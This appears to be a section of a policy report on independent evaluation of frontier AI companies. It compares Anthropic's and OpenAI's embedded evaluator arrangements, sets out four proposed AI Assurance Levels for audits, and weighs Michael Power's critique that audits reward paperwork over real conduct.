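### Evaluators inside AI companies

The FDA had legal authority to enter Purolea's factory, but outsiders mostly need a leading AI company's permission to examine it. Two such companies have recently expanded the access they allow.

Anthropic announced its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). It has given six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its employees. It compares these evaluators to the examiners that bank regulators place inside large banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with four organisations that study or test AI models.

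| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| What they can see | Roughly what an employee can | What falls within each organisation's agreed scope |
| Who publishes | METR, and Anthropic can't veto its reports | The assessors, independently |
| What the company can change | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

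Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish, so readers of a report on an Anthropic model need to know which terms the evaluator worked under.

Employee-like access is valuable because an evaluator may come across something that nobody thought to list. At the lender, that could mean noticing the cut-off change in a staff chat before anyone asked for a list of releases. An agreed scope makes such discoveries less likely, although four organisations with different specialities may examine more between them. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers that a bank can't withdraw, METR depends on Anthropic's agreement for its access.

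The right to redact is reasonable in principle, because a report might otherwise reveal a security weakness or a way around a model's safeguards. But a redaction can also remove a fact that would have changed a reader's mind, and the reader can't tell from the public version whether it has. Evaluators can reduce this risk by marking every redaction, explaining it, and stating whether their conclusion depends on the missing text. A delay in publishing matters most before a release, because a warning published three months later can't affect the decision to release the model.

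These arrangements are only weeks old, and the announcements are not assessments. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published in November 2026, analyzes OpenAI's recent progress using figures that OpenAI had already made public, so it does not show what embedded staff can find or whether a company will let them report it.

### Four proposed levels of assurance

"Independently assessed" could mean that assessors sent prompts to a model for three weeks or that they spent two years inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

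| Level | Main access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The model's outputs, selected documents and interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and actual practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, and records of release decisions | Gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined, and selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
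| AAL-3 | All models, staff and relevant internal messages, over several years | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, with unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

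The researchers call the costs loose estimates with very high uncertainty. They recommend AAL-1 as a general minimum for the most capable models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible.

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is the important one for establishing whether a control operated. At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. They can report that they found no evidence of a dangerous ability, but not that the company followed its own release procedure. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's tests, check that the model they examined is the one in use, and compare release decisions with the policy. Brundage and colleagues give an example of an AAL-2 conclusion about operating effectiveness, limited to one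 deployment, in which the auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it "followed" the release gate.

By these definitions, METR's access at Anthropic goes well beyond AAL-1 but doesn't reach AAL-3, which would also require several accredited auditors, payment from someone other than the audited company, and an oversight body that reads the unredacted reports. OpenAI's assessors could reach AAL-2 on some questions but not others, depending on their scopes. Nobody can assign a level from an announcement, because the level depends on what auditors do with their access.

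The scheme would have made the DSA audits easier to interpret. Holznagel and Zornetta both struggled to work out how much independent testing supported a positive opinion, and a stated level would have made that clear. But a company could advertise "AAL-2" without saying what the auditors examined. Brundage and colleagues want a body modelled on the PCAOB to audit the auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. They also want findings to lapse when an important assumption behind them stops being true. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in demand for these audits. That doesn't make the levels less useful for describing an audit, but it is a reason to ask for evidence that AAL-2 audits find problems that cheaper ones miss.

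### Do audits reward tidy records over safe conduct?

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits had spread from company accounts to areas such as hospitals and universities, where auditors could rarely judge the work itself. They checked the organisation's system of control instead, and organisations learned to produce whatever auditors could check. Auditing could then become a ritual that reassured people without giving them much information.

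Power described two ways this can go wrong. The paperwork can become detached from the work, so that a few staff satisfy the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. It can also make the work worse. If the lender's auditor praised detailed review notes, reviewers might spend ten minutes on the notes and two on the applicant.

Much of the DSA evidence supports Power. Auditors checked that platforms had procedures for assessing risks, and recommended more procedures. Albert criticizes even FTI's tougher audit on similar grounds, arguing that turning a new social problem into a checklist can put procedure ahead of real accountability. Poor paperwork also badly hurt platforms' results. Booking.com may have behaved well in many of the 30 cases where it received no verdict, and a platform with better files and worse conduct might have scored higher.

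A record commits a company to specific claims that others can check. It is hard to contradict a company that says only that it moderates content carefully, but Zalando published exact figures, so its auditors could recalculate them and show that they were wrong. Critics could challenge Facebook's lenient threshold for repeat offenders only because the audit process required Meta to disclose its definitions. Similarly, researchers could criticise Canada's visa assessment because the government had published it. Even a dishonest record can be useful, because an invented meeting can be checked against the calendars of everyone who supposedly attended.

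This reply is convincing only if somebody compares the record with evidence from elsewhere, such as raw data, a second system or the factory floor. The FDA did so at Purolea, and a complete set of procedures did not protect the company. In the audits of how platforms assess risks to society, auditors mostly compared one company document with another, so Power's description fits well.

The other condition is that a company can't avoid scrutiny by producing fewer records or finding a gentler auditor. In New York, an employer that publishes a poor ratio invites criticism, but if it publishes nothing, it looks the same as an employer with no tool to audit. After X changed auditors, the following year's report no longer included the most critical findings. More record-keeping wouldn't solve either problem. New York needs a list of the employers that use these tools, and the EU could require a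 new auditor to follow up on each of its predecessor's negative findings.
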